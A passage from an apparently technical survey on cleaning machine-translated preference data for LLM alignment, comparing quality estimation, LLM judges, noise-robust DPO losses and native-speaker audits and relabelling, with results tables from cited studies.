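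A correct answer doesn't prove that the translation is good either, since a capable model can guess what garbled wording means. The check doesn't help when both responses reach the right result and the label rewards the clearer explanation. Code is the other natural candidate for this check, because developers can run the programs in both responses and see whether only the chosen one still passes its tests.

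### Compared with quality estimation

The methods differ most obviously in how much computation they need. Abdullahi and colleagues found GEMBA-MQM too expensive to run on everything and applied it only to their test items, leaving about 15,000 translated training items without a score. For 100,000 preference pairs, a QE model has to produce 300,000 quick scores, while FAITH needs 300,000 answers from a model with 70 billion parameters. Judging the pairs again in both orders takes 200,000 calls, or 400,000 with the English control. Back-translation adds 300,000 translations before any judging, and cross-examination would require writing and answering about six million questions.

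QE scores are also easier to reproduce. A published QE model gives the same text the same score every time, whereas a judge behind a commercial interface can change or disappear, and most judges vary somewhat from run to run. GPT-OSS-120B's accuracy on the 23-language test varied by only 0.06 points over five runs, but different pairs may still have failed each time. Developers can limit the problem by using a judge with downloadable weights, turning off random sampling, and publishing the prompt and the list of dropped pairs.

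The extra expense of an LLM judge brings little benefit for rating translations, given that GPT-5.5 ranked translations into and out of Indian languages no better than the 2022 CometKiwi did (section 5). The benefit is larger where the judge sees the whole pair. The table compares the methods on cases from earlier sections. Its entries are inferred from what each method takes as input, not measured, and they assume a judge that reads the language well.

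| Case | QE | LLM rating one translation | Judging the pair again | Judging after back-translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Not" missing from the chosen response | Often caught if the text is short | Probably caught | Probably caught | Probably caught |
| "A crane" translated as the bird | Missed without the prompt | Missed without the prompt | Probably caught | Missed |
| Rhymes for "Moon" | Missed | Missed | Probably caught | Missed |
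| Text left in English | Unreliable | Probably caught | Depends on whether the judge minds | Missed |
| Both responses clumsy, label right | Often dropped | Often dropped | Usually kept | Usually kept |

Running QE first and sending only the lowest-scoring fifth of pairs to a judge would save most of the money, since it takes a fifth of the calls. In the collection of 10,000 pairs, that fifth contains 240 corrupted pairs and 1,760 sound ones. A judge that is right 90% of the time, with errors unrelated to the QE scores, would correctly remove 216 of the corrupted pairs and wrongly remove 176 sound ones, whereas discarding the whole fifth would lose all 1,760. But the other 360 corrupted pairs would not be judged, so 4.0% of the remaining collection would still be corrupted, compared with 0.7% after judging every pair.

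## What filtering changes in the trained model

Removing corrupted pairs doesn't necessarily improve the trained model, because a model can still train well with some wrong labels, and every filter also removes sound pairs.

### The Hindi experiment

Paul and colleagues tested this directly by training the same model on filtered and unfiltered Hindi translations. Their filter was an LLM judge with the FAITH rubric (section 6), not QE. They trained Nemotron-4-Mini-Hindi-4B-Base, a 4-billion-parameter model, with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which a model learns to imitate example answers, and then with DPO. Both stages mixed English data with the translations. The filter cut the Llama-3.1-405B translations from 200,000 to 100,000 examples in each stage. It cut Google's translations from 200,000 to 90,000 for SFT and to 80,000 for DPO.

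IFEval-Hi has 848 prompts written by Hindi specialists, with instructions that software can check. GSM8K-Hi contains school mathematics problems. GPT-4o rated the answers on the other two tests, from 1 to 10 on MTBench-Hi and from 1 to 5 on SubjectiveEval, a set of 91 open-ended questions. A Llama-based judge also rated fluency from 1 to 5.

| Translator | Data | IFEval-Hi | GSM8K-Hi | MTBench-Hi | SubjectiveEval | Fluency |
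|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | Filtered | 55.51 | 43.44 | 4.97 | 4.37 | 4.50 |
| Llama | Unfiltered | 57.10 | 44.28 | 4.51 | 4.39 | 4.50 |
| Google | Filtered | 55.67 | 43.44 | 4.62 | 4.37 | 4.39 |
| Google | Unfiltered | 58.84 | 43.59 | 5.01 | 4.24 | 4.42 |

Paul and colleagues conclude that filtering can make training more efficient without much loss of accuracy, and that noisy data aren't necessarily harmful. The scores are consistent with these conclusions, but most of the differences are too small to interpret. A score near 57% on 848 prompts has a standard error of about 1.7 points, so the difference between two models has a standard error of up to 2.4 points. Filtering lowered the IFEval-Hi score by 1.6 points with Llama's translations and by 3.2 with Google's, but neither drop is clearly more than chance.

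MTBench-Hi is even less reliable, because the team used only 40 of its 200 prompts. Filtering seems to raise the score by 0.46 with Llama's translations and lower it by 0.39 with Google's. In a separate series of SFT runs, the score went from 4.32 to 4.67, back down to 4.30 and up to 4.66 as the team increased the Hindi data in equal steps from 20,000 to 80,000 examples. Noise is the only obvious cause of swings that large, and there are no repeated runs to measure it. The two filtered models also have identical scores on GSM8K-Hi and SubjectiveEval, which could be a coincidence or a copying error.

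#### Half the data, but which half?

The experiment has no model trained on a random half of the translations, so the results can't show whether the filter picked the better half or the model needs only half the data. A random half might have done as well as the filtered one, because in the SFT runs the IFEval-Hi score stayed between 45.3 and 46.4 with between 20,000 and 100,000 filtered Llama translations.

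The filter also changed both the SFT and DPO stages at once. Results from the SFT runs can roughly separate the two effects, if DPO started from those same SFT models.

| Data | IFEval-Hi after SFT | After DPO | GSM8K-Hi after SFT | After DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, filtered | 46.39 | 55.51 | 40.86 | 43.44 |
| Llama, unfiltered | 43.77 | 57.10 | 43.44 | 44.28 |
| Google, filtered | 44.65 | 55.67 | 40.71 | 43.44 |
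| Google, unfiltered | 46.63 | 58.84 | 44.50 | 43.59 |

On IFEval-Hi, DPO added 9 to 11 points with filtered data and 12 to 13 with unfiltered data. On GSM8K-Hi, it added more with filtered data, but those models started from lower scores. These results give no evidence that corrupted pairs limited DPO's gains, though the English pairs in the mix may account for much of the gain in every row.

The efficiency claim leaves out the compute that the filter uses. An LLM needs about 2 operations per parameter to read a token and about 6 to train on it. A judge with 70 billion parameters that reads both the English and the Hindi text uses about 280 billion operations per Hindi token. Training a 4-billion-parameter model on that token twice, as the team did, takes about 48 billion in SFT and somewhat more in DPO. The judge reads all the data but filtering removes only half of the training, so the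 filter uses roughly ten times as much compute as it saves. Developers could still save compute overall by reusing the filtered data for many models, training a much larger one, or filtering with a small QE model.

#### No measure of safety

The filter may have reduced the share of unsafe examples, which Google translated in both collections, but the study reports no safety score. If the judge kept 40% of them, the same rate as for Google's preference pairs in general, their share of the Llama collection would fall from 5% to 4%. If the judge wrongly rated refusals as unhelpful, it could remove many more, and none of the five scores would show the loss.

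### Why a few random errors do little harm

Suppose that errors reverse each label with the same probability $\eta$, whatever the pair is about. If a clean label favours response $y_1$ with probability $p$, the recorded label favours it with probability

$$p' = (1-\eta)\,p + \eta\,(1-p) = \eta + (1-2\eta)\,p$$

If 6% of labels are reversed, a response preferred in 90% of clean labels is still preferred in about 85% of the noisy ones. The better response keeps its majority as long as the share of reversed labels, $\eta$, is below one half, so a model trained on enough data will still learn the right order.

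The errors do make the data less informative. When the two responses are close in quality, $n$ pairs with a share $\eta$ of reversed labels are about as informative as $n(1-2\eta)^2$ clean pairs. The loss is greater when one response is clearly better, because a reversed label is then more misleading. The table shows this calculation for the invented collection from sections 4 and 6, in which 600 of 10,000 pairs are corrupted, assuming that all 600 labels are reversed. The last column is for pairs with a reward gap of 2.

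| Filter | Pairs kept | Labels reversed | Worth in clean pairs, close responses | Worth in clean pairs, gap of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10,000 | 6% | 7,700 | 5,900 |
| QE, catching 40% | 8,000 | 4.5% | 6,600 | 5,400 |
| QE, catching 90% | 8,000 | 0.75% | 7,800 | 7,500 |
| LLM judge, 90% accurate | 8,520 | 0.7% | 8,300 | 8,000 |
| LLM judge, 70% accurate | 6,760 | 2.7% | 6,100 | 5,300 |

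A weak filter is worse than none by this measure, because discarding sound pairs loses more training signal than removing wrong labels recovers. The filter would help if the developer replaced the lost pairs by translating and filtering more English data. A filtered set of 10,000 pairs, with 4.5% of labels reversed, would be worth about 8,300 clean pairs with close responses, compared with 7,700 for the unfiltered collection.

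#### Reward models trained on noisy ratings

In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) replaced a share of the labels in HelpSteer2, an English preference dataset, with random ones and trained a reward model based on Llama-3.1-8B. The labels have seven levels, from "significantly worse" to "significantly better", so a random label reverses a preference only three times in seven. The second column therefore estimates the share of labels that were reversed. The other columns give accuracy on two English tests and on Chat Hard, the part of RewardBench with difficult chat comparisons.

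| Labels replaced | Labels reversed (estimate) | RewardBench | Chat Hard | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 84.3% | 72.8% | 65.4% |
| 25% | 11% | 80.4% | 67.8% | 65.5% |
| 50% | 21% | 75.7% | 63.6% | 62.9% |
| 75% | 32% | 72.2% | 54.8% | 59.7% |
| 100% | 43% | 53.2% | 44.1% | 45.2% |

Reversing about 11% of the labels lowered the reward model's score by 4 points on RewardBench but did not lower it on RM-Bench. By the rough estimates in sections 2 and 4, translation changes only 2% to 3% of safety labels, so these errors might lower a reward model's score by about a point if they were random.

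In another set of runs, Afsharrad and colleagues moved labels up or down by one level, which can turn a slight preference into a tie but never reverse it. RewardBench accuracy stayed between 80.8% and 84.6% and was highest when they moved every label. Translation that changes margins without changing the order may therefore be nearly harmless to a reward model. But their training method learns the boundaries between the seven levels, and a reward model trained on plain "chosen" and "rejected" labels may be less robust.

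#### DPO with planted flips

In *PLC-DPO*, Cho, Ahn and Yun (2026) swapped the chosen and rejected responses in a random share of UltraFeedback pairs, then trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model with several DPO variants designed for noisy labels. The table shows how often, on 80 prompts, a reward model preferred each resulting model's responses to those of a model trained with ordinary DPO on the original data.

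| Method | 5% flipped | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dr.DPO | 51.3% | 46.3% | 43.1% | 33.8% |
| γ-PO | 51.9% | 48.8% | 43.8% | 31.3% |
| RE-PO | 46.9% | 48.1% | 40.6% | 38.8% |
| ROPO | 55.6% | 55.0% | 65.0% | 56.9% |
| PLC-DPO | 66.9% | 65.6% | 71.3% | 61.9% |

With up to 10% of labels flipped, the first three methods still performed about as well as DPO on the original labels, but at 30% they did far worse. With 80 prompts, each figure has a standard error of more than 5 points. Retraining ordinary DPO with other random seeds also gave win rates on these prompts with a standard deviation of 7.8 points. The table therefore can't show whether flipping 5% of the labels does a little harm or none.

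ROPO and PLC-DPO were much more robust. ROPO combines a modified loss with repeated filtering during training. In a second experiment, Cho and colleagues compared a 7-billion-parameter model trained with ROPO to one trained with ordinary DPO on the same data from Nectar, another English collection. ROPO won 69.3% of comparisons when 30% of the labels were flipped but only 25.9% when none were. The filtering may not be the only cause, since the loss differs too. Translated collections with a few per cent of wrong labels are closer to the clean case, where ROPO did badly.

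### Errors that cluster

Random flips are probably a poor model of translation errors. A translator that translates "drugs" as "medicine" will tend to do so in every pair about drugs, and one that refuses to translate harmful text mainly damages the pairs meant to teach safety. If the 600 corrupted pairs are all among 1,000 pairs on one topic, 60% of the labels on that topic are wrong. The model then learns the wrong preference for that topic, while its average score on a general test may barely change.

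A weak filter would still leave the topic with more wrong labels than right ones. If QE catches 40% of the corrupted pairs and drops about 19% of the sound ones, as in section 4, 360 wrong labels and about 325 right ones remain. A filter that catches 90% of the corrupted pairs would leave 60 wrong labels and about 340 right ones, enough for the model to learn the correct preference. Filtering therefore helps more when errors cluster, provided it catches most of them. Developers would need to test the trained model on each topic separately to see the benefit, and the Hindi study has no such breakdown for safety.

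### Filtering the English pairs first

Many preference labels are doubtful even before translation. In *When Data Is the Algorithm*, Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) used a reward model to score the responses in five public DPO collections. In four of them, including UltraFeedback, the chosen response received the higher score in only 70% to 80% of pairs. Cho and colleagues used a different reward model, which disagreed with 22.9% of the labels in a sample of 8,000 UltraFeedback pairs. Some of these disagreements must be reward model errors.

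Djuhera and colleagues then built a new collection, UltraMix, from all five. They dropped pairs whose label disagreed with the reward model's scores, pairs with poorly written prompts, pairs whose chosen response had a low reward, and duplicates. This left 170,000 pairs. The table compares the average scores over 14 benchmarks of models trained on UltraMix and models trained on TuluDPO, the best of the original collections.

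| Training data | Pairs | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| TuluDPO | about 270,000 | 53.96 | 59.56 |
| UltraMix, first version | 170,000 | 54.16 | 60.48 |
| UltraMix, final version | 190,000 | 56.04 | 62.05 |

The first version had a slightly higher average than TuluDPO, but with Llama it scored lower on nine of the 14 benchmarks, including instruction following and code. The filters had removed too many information-seeking and reasoning examples. Djuhera and colleagues put back 17,000 mathematics and code pairs that passed the reward check, and then 3,000 information-seeking and reasoning pairs with high rewards but only average prompts. The final version beat TuluDPO on 13 benchmarks with Llama and on all 14 with Qwen. It also had a higher average with each of six other models.

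These gains come only partly from dropping disputed pairs. Djuhera and colleagues report that no single filter was enough, and UltraMix also draws on more sources than TuluDPO. The result is still relevant to translated data, because the share of English labels that are disputed is several times the share that translation seems to spoil. A developer could run the reward model on the English pairs and translate only those that pass. Reward models work best in English, and the developer wouldn't have to pay to translate the discarded pairs. Many of the disputed pairs presumably also have small margins, so dropping them would remove pairs that translation is most likely to corrupt.

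QE filters could cause similar losses in instruction following. If a filter removes long or technical responses more often than others, the developer should compare the mix of tasks before and after filtering and add examples to the categories that shrank.

### Translator quality in safety training

The choice of translator seems to matter very little for one kind of alignment data. *LASA* (Yang, Liu et al., 2026) trained models to refuse harmful requests using data in English, Chinese and Korean, and tested them in ten languages. The method reads the model's internal state at a middle layer, where texts with the same meaning have similar representations across languages. A small classifier uses this state to decide whether the request is harmful. If it is, the software gives the model a written reminder to refuse.

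They repeated the training of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with three translators and measured how many harmful prompts from MultiJail (section 4) drew an unsafe answer.

| Translator of the training data | Average over ten languages | Swahili | Bengali |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety training with LASA | 21.0% | 46% | 39% |
| GPT-4o | 1.7% | 8% | 5% |
| NLLB | 1.4% | 5% | 4% |
| Google Translate | 1.9% | 9% | 4% |

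The scores for single languages are whole percentages, which suggests 100 prompts per language. The three averages would then correspond to 17, 14 and 19 unsafe answers out of 1,000, differences that chance could easily explain.

Rough translation should do little damage to refusal data, because the desired answer is nearly always a short refusal and a harmful request usually remains recognisable in clumsy Korean. A preference between two helpful answers depends on finer details. The experiment also doesn't test translation into a low-resource language, since Swahili and Bengali appear only in the test prompts. And because the comparison counts only unsafe answers, it can't show whether mistranslated prompts taught a model to refuse harmless requests.

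### Correcting the loss instead of dropping pairs

A developer who knows how often labels are wrong can keep every pair and change the DPO loss to allow for the errors. Cho and colleagues cite *Provably Robust DPO*, by Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), as an example of a loss that assumes one error rate for the whole collection. Let $\ell(y_w, y_l)$ be the ordinary DPO loss for one pair (section 1), $\ell(y_l, y_w)$ the loss with the labels swapped, and $\varepsilon$ the assumed share of reversed labels. The corrected loss is

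$$\ell_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(y_w, y_l) - \varepsilon\,\ell(y_l, y_w)}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.06$, this is about 1.07 times the ordinary loss minus 0.07 times the swapped loss. For any single pair the result may be too high or too low, but if 6% of labels really are reversed at random, the errors cancel on average. To see this, write $\ell^+$ for the loss with the true label and $\ell^-$ for the loss with the false one. The recorded label is right with probability $1-\varepsilon$ and wrong with probability $\varepsilon$, so the expected value is

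$$\frac{(1-\varepsilon)\big[(1-\varepsilon)\ell^+ - \varepsilon\ell^-\big] + \varepsilon\big[(1-\varepsilon)\ell^- - \varepsilon\ell^+\big]}{1-2\varepsilon} = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)^2 - \varepsilon^2}{1-2\varepsilon}\,\ell^+ = \ell^+$$

This correction works only if $\varepsilon$ is right and below one half. If the true rate is 6% and the developer assumes 3%, about half of the distortion remains. If the assumed rate is too high, the model becomes more confident in the labels than clean data would make it. The subtracted term also lets the corrected loss fall without limit as the model separates the two responses further, so long training can push the model towards extreme confidence even in wrong labels.

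Native speakers can estimate the error rate by relabelling a random sample, but a small sample gives a wide range (section 5). A single rate also suits translated data poorly, since errors cluster by topic and affect small margins most. QE scores could help without removing any data. In the example from section 4, 12% of the pairs in the lowest-scoring fifth are corrupted, compared with 4.5% of the rest. If native speakers had checked a sample of each group, the developer could use $\varepsilon = 0.12$ for the lowest-scoring fifth and $\varepsilon = 0.045$ for the rest. The formula still can't represent pairs whose margin has vanished, because it assumes that one of the two orders is right.

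PLC-DPO handles such pairs and doesn't need to know the error rate in advance. It compares the gap between the two responses' implicit rewards with the typical gap at that point in training. If the gap strongly supports the label, training proceeds as usual. If it strongly contradicts the label, the method gives more weight to the reversed label. If it does neither, the method gives more weight to a term that discourages a strong preference for either response. The first 7% of training uses ordinary DPO so that the model has learned something before label correction begins. When Cho and colleagues replaced 30% of the pairs with pairs whose responses had equal scores, PLC-DPO beat ordinary DPO trained on the same data in 68.5% of comparisons, up from 58.3% without the replacements.

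PLC-DPO is much worse at finding errors in difficult pairs. Cho and colleagues measured how often it gave a flipped pair a higher weight for reversal than an intact one, where 50% is guessing. With 20% of labels flipped at random, the figure was 73%. When they chose hard pairs to flip instead, it was 49% with 20% flipped and 29% with 5% flipped, so in the last case the intact pair usually got the higher weight. Pairs corrupted by translation probably resemble the hard pairs, because preferences with small margins are the easiest to reverse. PLC-DPO also relies on the judgement of the model being trained, which is likely to be weakest in the languages where translation does the most damage.

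## Native annotation in low-resource languages

The main reason to ask native speakers is that LLM judges and reward models are often least reliable in the languages where translation damages the data most. Native speakers can do three jobs. In an audit, they check a random sample of translated pairs so that the developer can estimate how many labels are wrong. In relabelling, they read every translated pair and give it a new label. In native collection, they write or choose prompts in their own language and judge responses written in it, so no translation is needed.

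### What each job fixes

| Problem | Audit | Relabelling | Native collection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation reversed the label | Counts it | Corrects it | Doesn't arise |
| Translation erased the margin | Counts it | Finds it, so the developer can drop the pair | Doesn't arise |
| Clumsy or garbled translation | Counts it, if annotators record it | Leaves it in the data | Doesn't arise |
| English data lack locally important questions | Doesn't help | Doesn't help | Supplies them |
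| Annotators make mistakes | Distorts the estimate | Adds wrong labels | Adds wrong labels |

Relabelling keeps more data than filtering. If translation drops the word "neighbour's" from a question about opening a door (section 2), a filter can only discard the pair, but a native speaker can swap its labels.

Some teams also have people edit the translations. Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages*, translated 10,000 examples from PKU-SafeRLHF, an English collection of safety preferences, into Hausa with Google Translate. Editors reviewed 3,000 of them, correcting grammar, checking meaning, adjusting formality and replacing Western organisations and situations with local ones. Machine translation had softened harmful language, so they restored the harmful intent in rejected responses. They also checked that each chosen response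 was still a proper refusal.

For *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026), native speakers of Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili first corrected Google's translations of English safety prompts, then rewrote the prompts to match how people in their communities would ask. The dataset has no competing responses, but the same two steps would work for preference pairs.

### Questions that English collections lack

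Even a perfect translation of an English pair contains a question chosen for English speakers. *Pragyaan* (Rachamalla, Konakalla and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks for breakfast ideas. An answer from English data might suggest pancakes and cereal, while many Indian users would expect idli, dosa or poha. If the rejected response had suggested those dishes, an Indian annotator might reverse the label. But relabelling can't add new questions, such as a request for a Sanskrit festival greeting, which is one of the categories in the *Pragyaan* collection.

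Pragyaan, which has 100,000 preference examples in ten Indian languages, is a compromise between translation and native collection. An LLM translated English text, and annotators then edited it, sometimes adding Indian references or writing a new prompt and response.

Native speakers don't necessarily write questions about their own culture. For *CARE*, Guo, Naous and colleagues (2025) searched Aya, a large multilingual collection written by native speakers, and found only 457 culturally relevant examples among 14,210 in Arabic. They then asked Chinese, Arab and Japanese students living abroad to write more, drawing on online posts about culture shock. The students added 646 questions about social norms and everyday knowledge that local people take for granted.

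Local questions can also be written originally in English. The African safety benchmark by Abdullahi and colleagues (section 6) uses English questions from a project in which 155 experts, including doctors, teachers and religious leaders, wrote 8,091 queries in seven languages. Translation can still damage these local questions.

### A large collection, mostly in large languages

*HelpSteer3-Preference* contains 40,476 human-labelled pairs, including 8,063 in 13 languages other than English. Its multilingual prompts come from conversations shared by ChatGPT users, and the responses come from 17 language models. Three to five people rated each pair on a scale from "much better" for one response to "much better" for the other. Annotators of the multilingual pairs had to be fluent in the relevant language and were supposed to penalise answers in the wrong language. They also had to justify each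 choice in English, which excludes people who speak only the target language.

Agreement on the multilingual pairs was high, with a weighted Cohen's kappa of 0.857. However, the team kept only the three closest ratings for each pair and dropped the pair if even those differed too much, so agreement among all the original ratings must have been lower.

The team trained one reward model on the multilingual pairs and another on the English ones.

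| Training pairs | RM-Bench | RM-Bench, hard comparisons | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilingual | 82.4% | 80.0% | 69.4% |
| English | 79.9% | 71.1% | 73.7% |

In the hard comparisons, the worse response is longer or more heavily formatted, and this caused fewer errors in the multilingual model. Both tests are in English, so the scores show that the multilingual labels are useful for training, but they don't measure how well the model judges responses in Korean or Polish.

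The collection doesn't help much with low-resource languages. Chinese makes up 30% of the multilingual pairs, and Indonesian, the smallest of the 13 languages, makes up 2.1%, or about 170 pairs. The team also removed potentially unsafe prompts, so developers need another source of pairs for training refusals.

Native data are scarce even in some languages with many speakers. More than 200 million people speak Indonesian, yet Wiyono, Anugraha and colleagues (2025) describe *IndoPref* as the first multi-domain Indonesian preference dataset written entirely by people. For Basque, *Pipeline Analysis for Developing Instruct LLMs in Low-Resource Languages* (2024) reports that no preference dataset existed and that manual feedback was costly, so the team machine-translated UltraFeedback, producing 61,135 pairs. Even test sets are often translations. *Relic* (2025) tests reward models in low-resource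 Indian languages on human-reviewed translations of three English collections.

The supply of annotators also affects which languages researchers choose. *AfriGuard* (2026), a safety dataset in ten African languages, lists the availability of qualified annotators among its selection criteria.

### Native and translated data compared

Guo and colleagues come closest to a direct comparison. Native speakers rated nine models' responses to each cultural question from 1 to 10, and the highest- and lowest-rated responses formed a preference pair. The team then used DPO to train four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on these pairs or on other collections. GPT-4o scored the trained models' answers to 150 new cultural questions per language, also from 1 to 10. The table shows the average score across the four models.

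| DPO data | Arabic | Chinese | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.84 | 5.27 | 3.46 |
| UltraFeedback, translated | 4.18 | 5.35 | not tested |
| OpenOrca, translated | 3.99 | 5.11 | 3.25 |
| HelpSteer3, not translated | not tested | 5.03 | 3.42 |
| CARE, not translated | **4.29** | **5.75** | **3.68** |

CARE had the highest average in all three languages, but this doesn't prove that native data are better in general. Its training and test questions are both about culture, while the other collections are general. HelpSteer3 also has human labels and untranslated text, yet training on it slightly lowered the average scores. The topic therefore seems to matter more here than whether the data are translated.

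In Arabic, translated UltraFeedback produced about three quarters of the improvement that CARE did, but it used about 2,000 pairs, while CARE used 644 training questions. CARE also benefits from a wide quality gap between the two responses in each pair, because they are the best and worst of many. A cleaner experiment would compare labels from native speakers with labels carried over from English on the same questions and responses.

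#### Edited and unedited Hausa

Lemofouet and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on either the 3,000 edited examples or all 10,000. Gemini judged the trained models' responses to 500 harmful and 200 harmless Hausa prompts. Refusal quality is a score from 0 to 100 for how well the model wrote its refusals in Hausa.

| Training | Harmless prompts refused | Helpfulness | Refusal quality |
|---|---|---|---|
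| None | 9.6% | 25.6% | 2.1 |
| SFT, edited only | 40.5% | 18.0% | 23.8 |
| SFT, all | 24.5% | 26.0% | 35.0 |
| SFT and DPO, edited only | 11.0% | 25.5% | 2.3 |
| SFT and DPO, all | 11.0% | 23.5% | 3.6 |

Adding 7,000 unedited translations clearly improved SFT, but the larger set has more than three times as many examples, so this result doesn't show whether editing helps. Training on the same 3,000 examples before and after editing would show the effect of editing.

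The DPO results are harder to interpret. Lemofouet and colleagues suggest that DPO sharpens the decision to refuse without rewarding fluent Hausa. But both DPO models score almost the same as the untrained model, which could also mean that DPO largely undid SFT or started from the wrong model. Every model counted as refusing all 500 harmful prompts, including the untrained one, which often failed to produce coherent Hausa. The test therefore can't show which training made a model safer.

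Lemofouet and colleagues' explanation for why the unedited pairs didn't help DPO is more relevant to filtering. They say these pairs contrast two safe responses, so they teach little about refusing. The edited and unedited examples came from the same English pool, balanced by type of harm. The difference may have arisen because translation softened the rejected responses in both groups and editors restored the harm only in the edited group. Many unedited pairs would then have lost the contrast between a safe and a harmful response. They don't report how many pairs changed this way, and some may already have contained two safe responses in English.

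### Avoiding translated responses in Norwegian

Translated text can sound unnatural even when its labels are correct. Samuel, Øvrelid and colleagues (2025) tested a method that never trains a model on translated responses in *Fluent Alignment with Disfluent Judges*. They started with NorMistral 11B, a model already trained on a large amount of Norwegian text, and briefly trained it on 1,000 English conversations to teach it the chat format.

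They then used on-policy reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from responses it has just written. The model wrote eight responses to each translated prompt, and an LLM judge scored them using an English reference answer. Training made the higher-scoring responses more likely. A second model started from the same NorMistral checkpoint but learned by imitating machine-translated responses.

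Five native speakers compared the fluency of answers to 100 prompts from these two models and Mistral Nemo, the LLM that had served as the judge. The on-policy model beat the model trained on translations 67.5% of the time, counting each tie as half a win. About a third of the comparisons were ties, so it won roughly 51 of the 100 and lost 16. It also beat Mistral Nemo 91.8% of the time.

The two Norwegian models differed in training method as well as data, but another experiment isolates the effect of translation. The team machine-translated the 1,000 initial English conversations and left the later reinforcement learning unchanged. The final model's score on an automatic fluency measure fell from 94.2 to 91.0. Models trained directly on translated responses scored from 68.2 with a small conventional translation system to 85.7 with Tower-Plus, the largest of the five translators. The main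 on-policy model scored 92.2.

This method avoids carrying labels across languages, because the judge scores new responses in Norwegian. It still needs a base model that writes fluently in the language and a judge that can evaluate responses in it. Norwegian has both, but languages such as Fongbe or Ewe probably lack at least one. The native speakers rated only fluency, so their choices don't show which model gave more helpful or safer answers.

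### When native speakers change a label

*Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) shows how a label can change when annotators read the original instead of a translation. The researchers studied how models respond to users' false statements in English, German, Chinese, Hindi and Yoruba. Annotators marked phrases that refuted a statement, pushed back indirectly, praised it or confirmed it. For the languages other than English, a lead annotator first labelled an English machine translation. Two native speakers per language then looked at those labels and marked the original text, making changes where they disagreed.

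In a few cases, both native speakers overruled the English label. The German annotators did not count *bildhaft* or *praxisnah* as praise, although "vivid" and "practical" can sound like compliments in English. When both Hindi or both Yoruba speakers disagreed with the lead annotator, it was usually because the English labels contained a mistake, such as a missed phrase. A changed label therefore doesn't always mean that translation altered the meaning, and an audit should record the reason for each change.

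The study probably underestimates how often native speakers would choose a different label, because they saw the English labels first. Agreement between each language's two annotators (Cohen's kappa) was 0.87 to 0.89 in Chinese, Hindi and Yoruba, but only 0.82 in English, where annotators had no existing labels to guide them. German was an exception, at 0.80. The researchers showed annotators the English labels because training all ten to apply the categories independently would have taken too long.

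These labels describe phrases rather than preferences, and the translations were into English. The study is therefore most relevant to back-translation checks (section 6), where the same kind of mistake can occur.

### How reliable are the annotators?

Native speakers disagree with one another even about simple questions. The studies measured agreement in different ways, so the figures below are not directly comparable.

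| Task | Agreement | What to keep in mind |
|---|---|---|
| Irish grammar, three speakers | 77% | Each item has a correct answer |
| Norwegian fluency, five speakers | 83% match the consensus | Excludes ties |
| HelpSteer3, multilingual pairs | Kappa of 0.857 | The team had removed outliers |
| CARE, cultural responses | Alpha of 0.84 to 0.92 | The responses came from models of very different ability |

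*Irish-BLiMP* (2025) tests whether people or models can pick the grammatical sentence from two similar ones. Its three native Irish speakers were right 90% of the time on average. Choosing between two helpful answers is usually less clear-cut, so a developer shouldn't expect a single annotator to be right more than 90% of the time.

Annotators can also apply the wrong standard, as when native speakers checking M-RewardBench picked helpful but harmful responses (section 2). Annotators' training may matter too. In HelpSteer3, annotators of the multilingual pairs more often called one response only slightly better, while annotators of the English pairs gave stronger verdicts. Different companies supplied the two groups, and the HelpSteer3 team suggests that training may explain the difference, or that the multilingual prompts were easier and the responses closer in quality. A developer who drops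 pairs with small margins could therefore remove one company's work more often than another's.

Native speakers don't always know the subject they are annotating. Guo and colleagues asked native speakers whether they knew the answers to cultural questions without looking them up. They said they did for 71% of the Chinese questions, 74% of the Arabic ones and 63% of the Japanese ones, but for only 17% of the Japanese questions about specific cultural items. Annotators need time to check facts, or they may reward answers that sound right but are wrong.

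Data sold or published as human work also need checking. In the pushback study, Hindi speakers found ungrammatical sentences that looked like old machine translation in a test set whose documentation credits professional human translators. In a blind comparison of 50 examples, a new translation by Gemini 2.5 Pro got 45% of the votes and an edited version of the original got 38%, leaving about 17% for the original.

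#### Time and money

Each Norwegian annotator took 15 to 20 hours to compare 300 pairs, or three to four minutes per pair. At that speed, having three people each relabel the same 10,000 pairs would take 1,500 to 2,000 hours in total. Crowd workers in the pushback study earned $18 an hour for a different task. At that rate, relabelling would cost $27,000 to $36,000, not counting recruitment, training and checks.

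An audit of 200 pairs by three people would take 30 to 40 hours and cost $540 to $720. Many developers could afford that for several languages. If a language has only a few qualified annotators, their time may be a bigger obstacle than the cost.

### An audit of 200 pairs

Suppose a developer has 10,000 translated pairs in one language and draws 200 at random. Native speakers read each prompt with its two responses in random order, without seeing the labels. They can choose either response or call them equally good. Allowing ties matters because, if translation has erased the difference in quality between the responses, a forced choice would agree with the label half the time by chance.

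In this invented example, the native speakers contradict the label or see no difference in 20 of the 200 pairs. The estimated corruption rate is 10%. A standard formula, the Wilson interval, gives the uncertainty from the sample size:

$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}}$$

With $\hat p = 0.10$, $n = 200$ and $z = 1.96$ for 95% confidence, the interval runs from about 7% to 15%. The whole collection would contain about 700 to 1,500 corrupted pairs. Checking 800 pairs would narrow the interval to about 8% to 12%.

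The formula doesn't account for annotators' mistakes. Suppose they wrongly reject a share $e$ of the sound labels and wrongly accept the same share of the bad ones. If the true corruption rate is $c$, the audit finds a rate of

$$o = c(1-e) + (1-c)e, \quad \text{so} \quad c = \frac{o-e}{1-2e}$$

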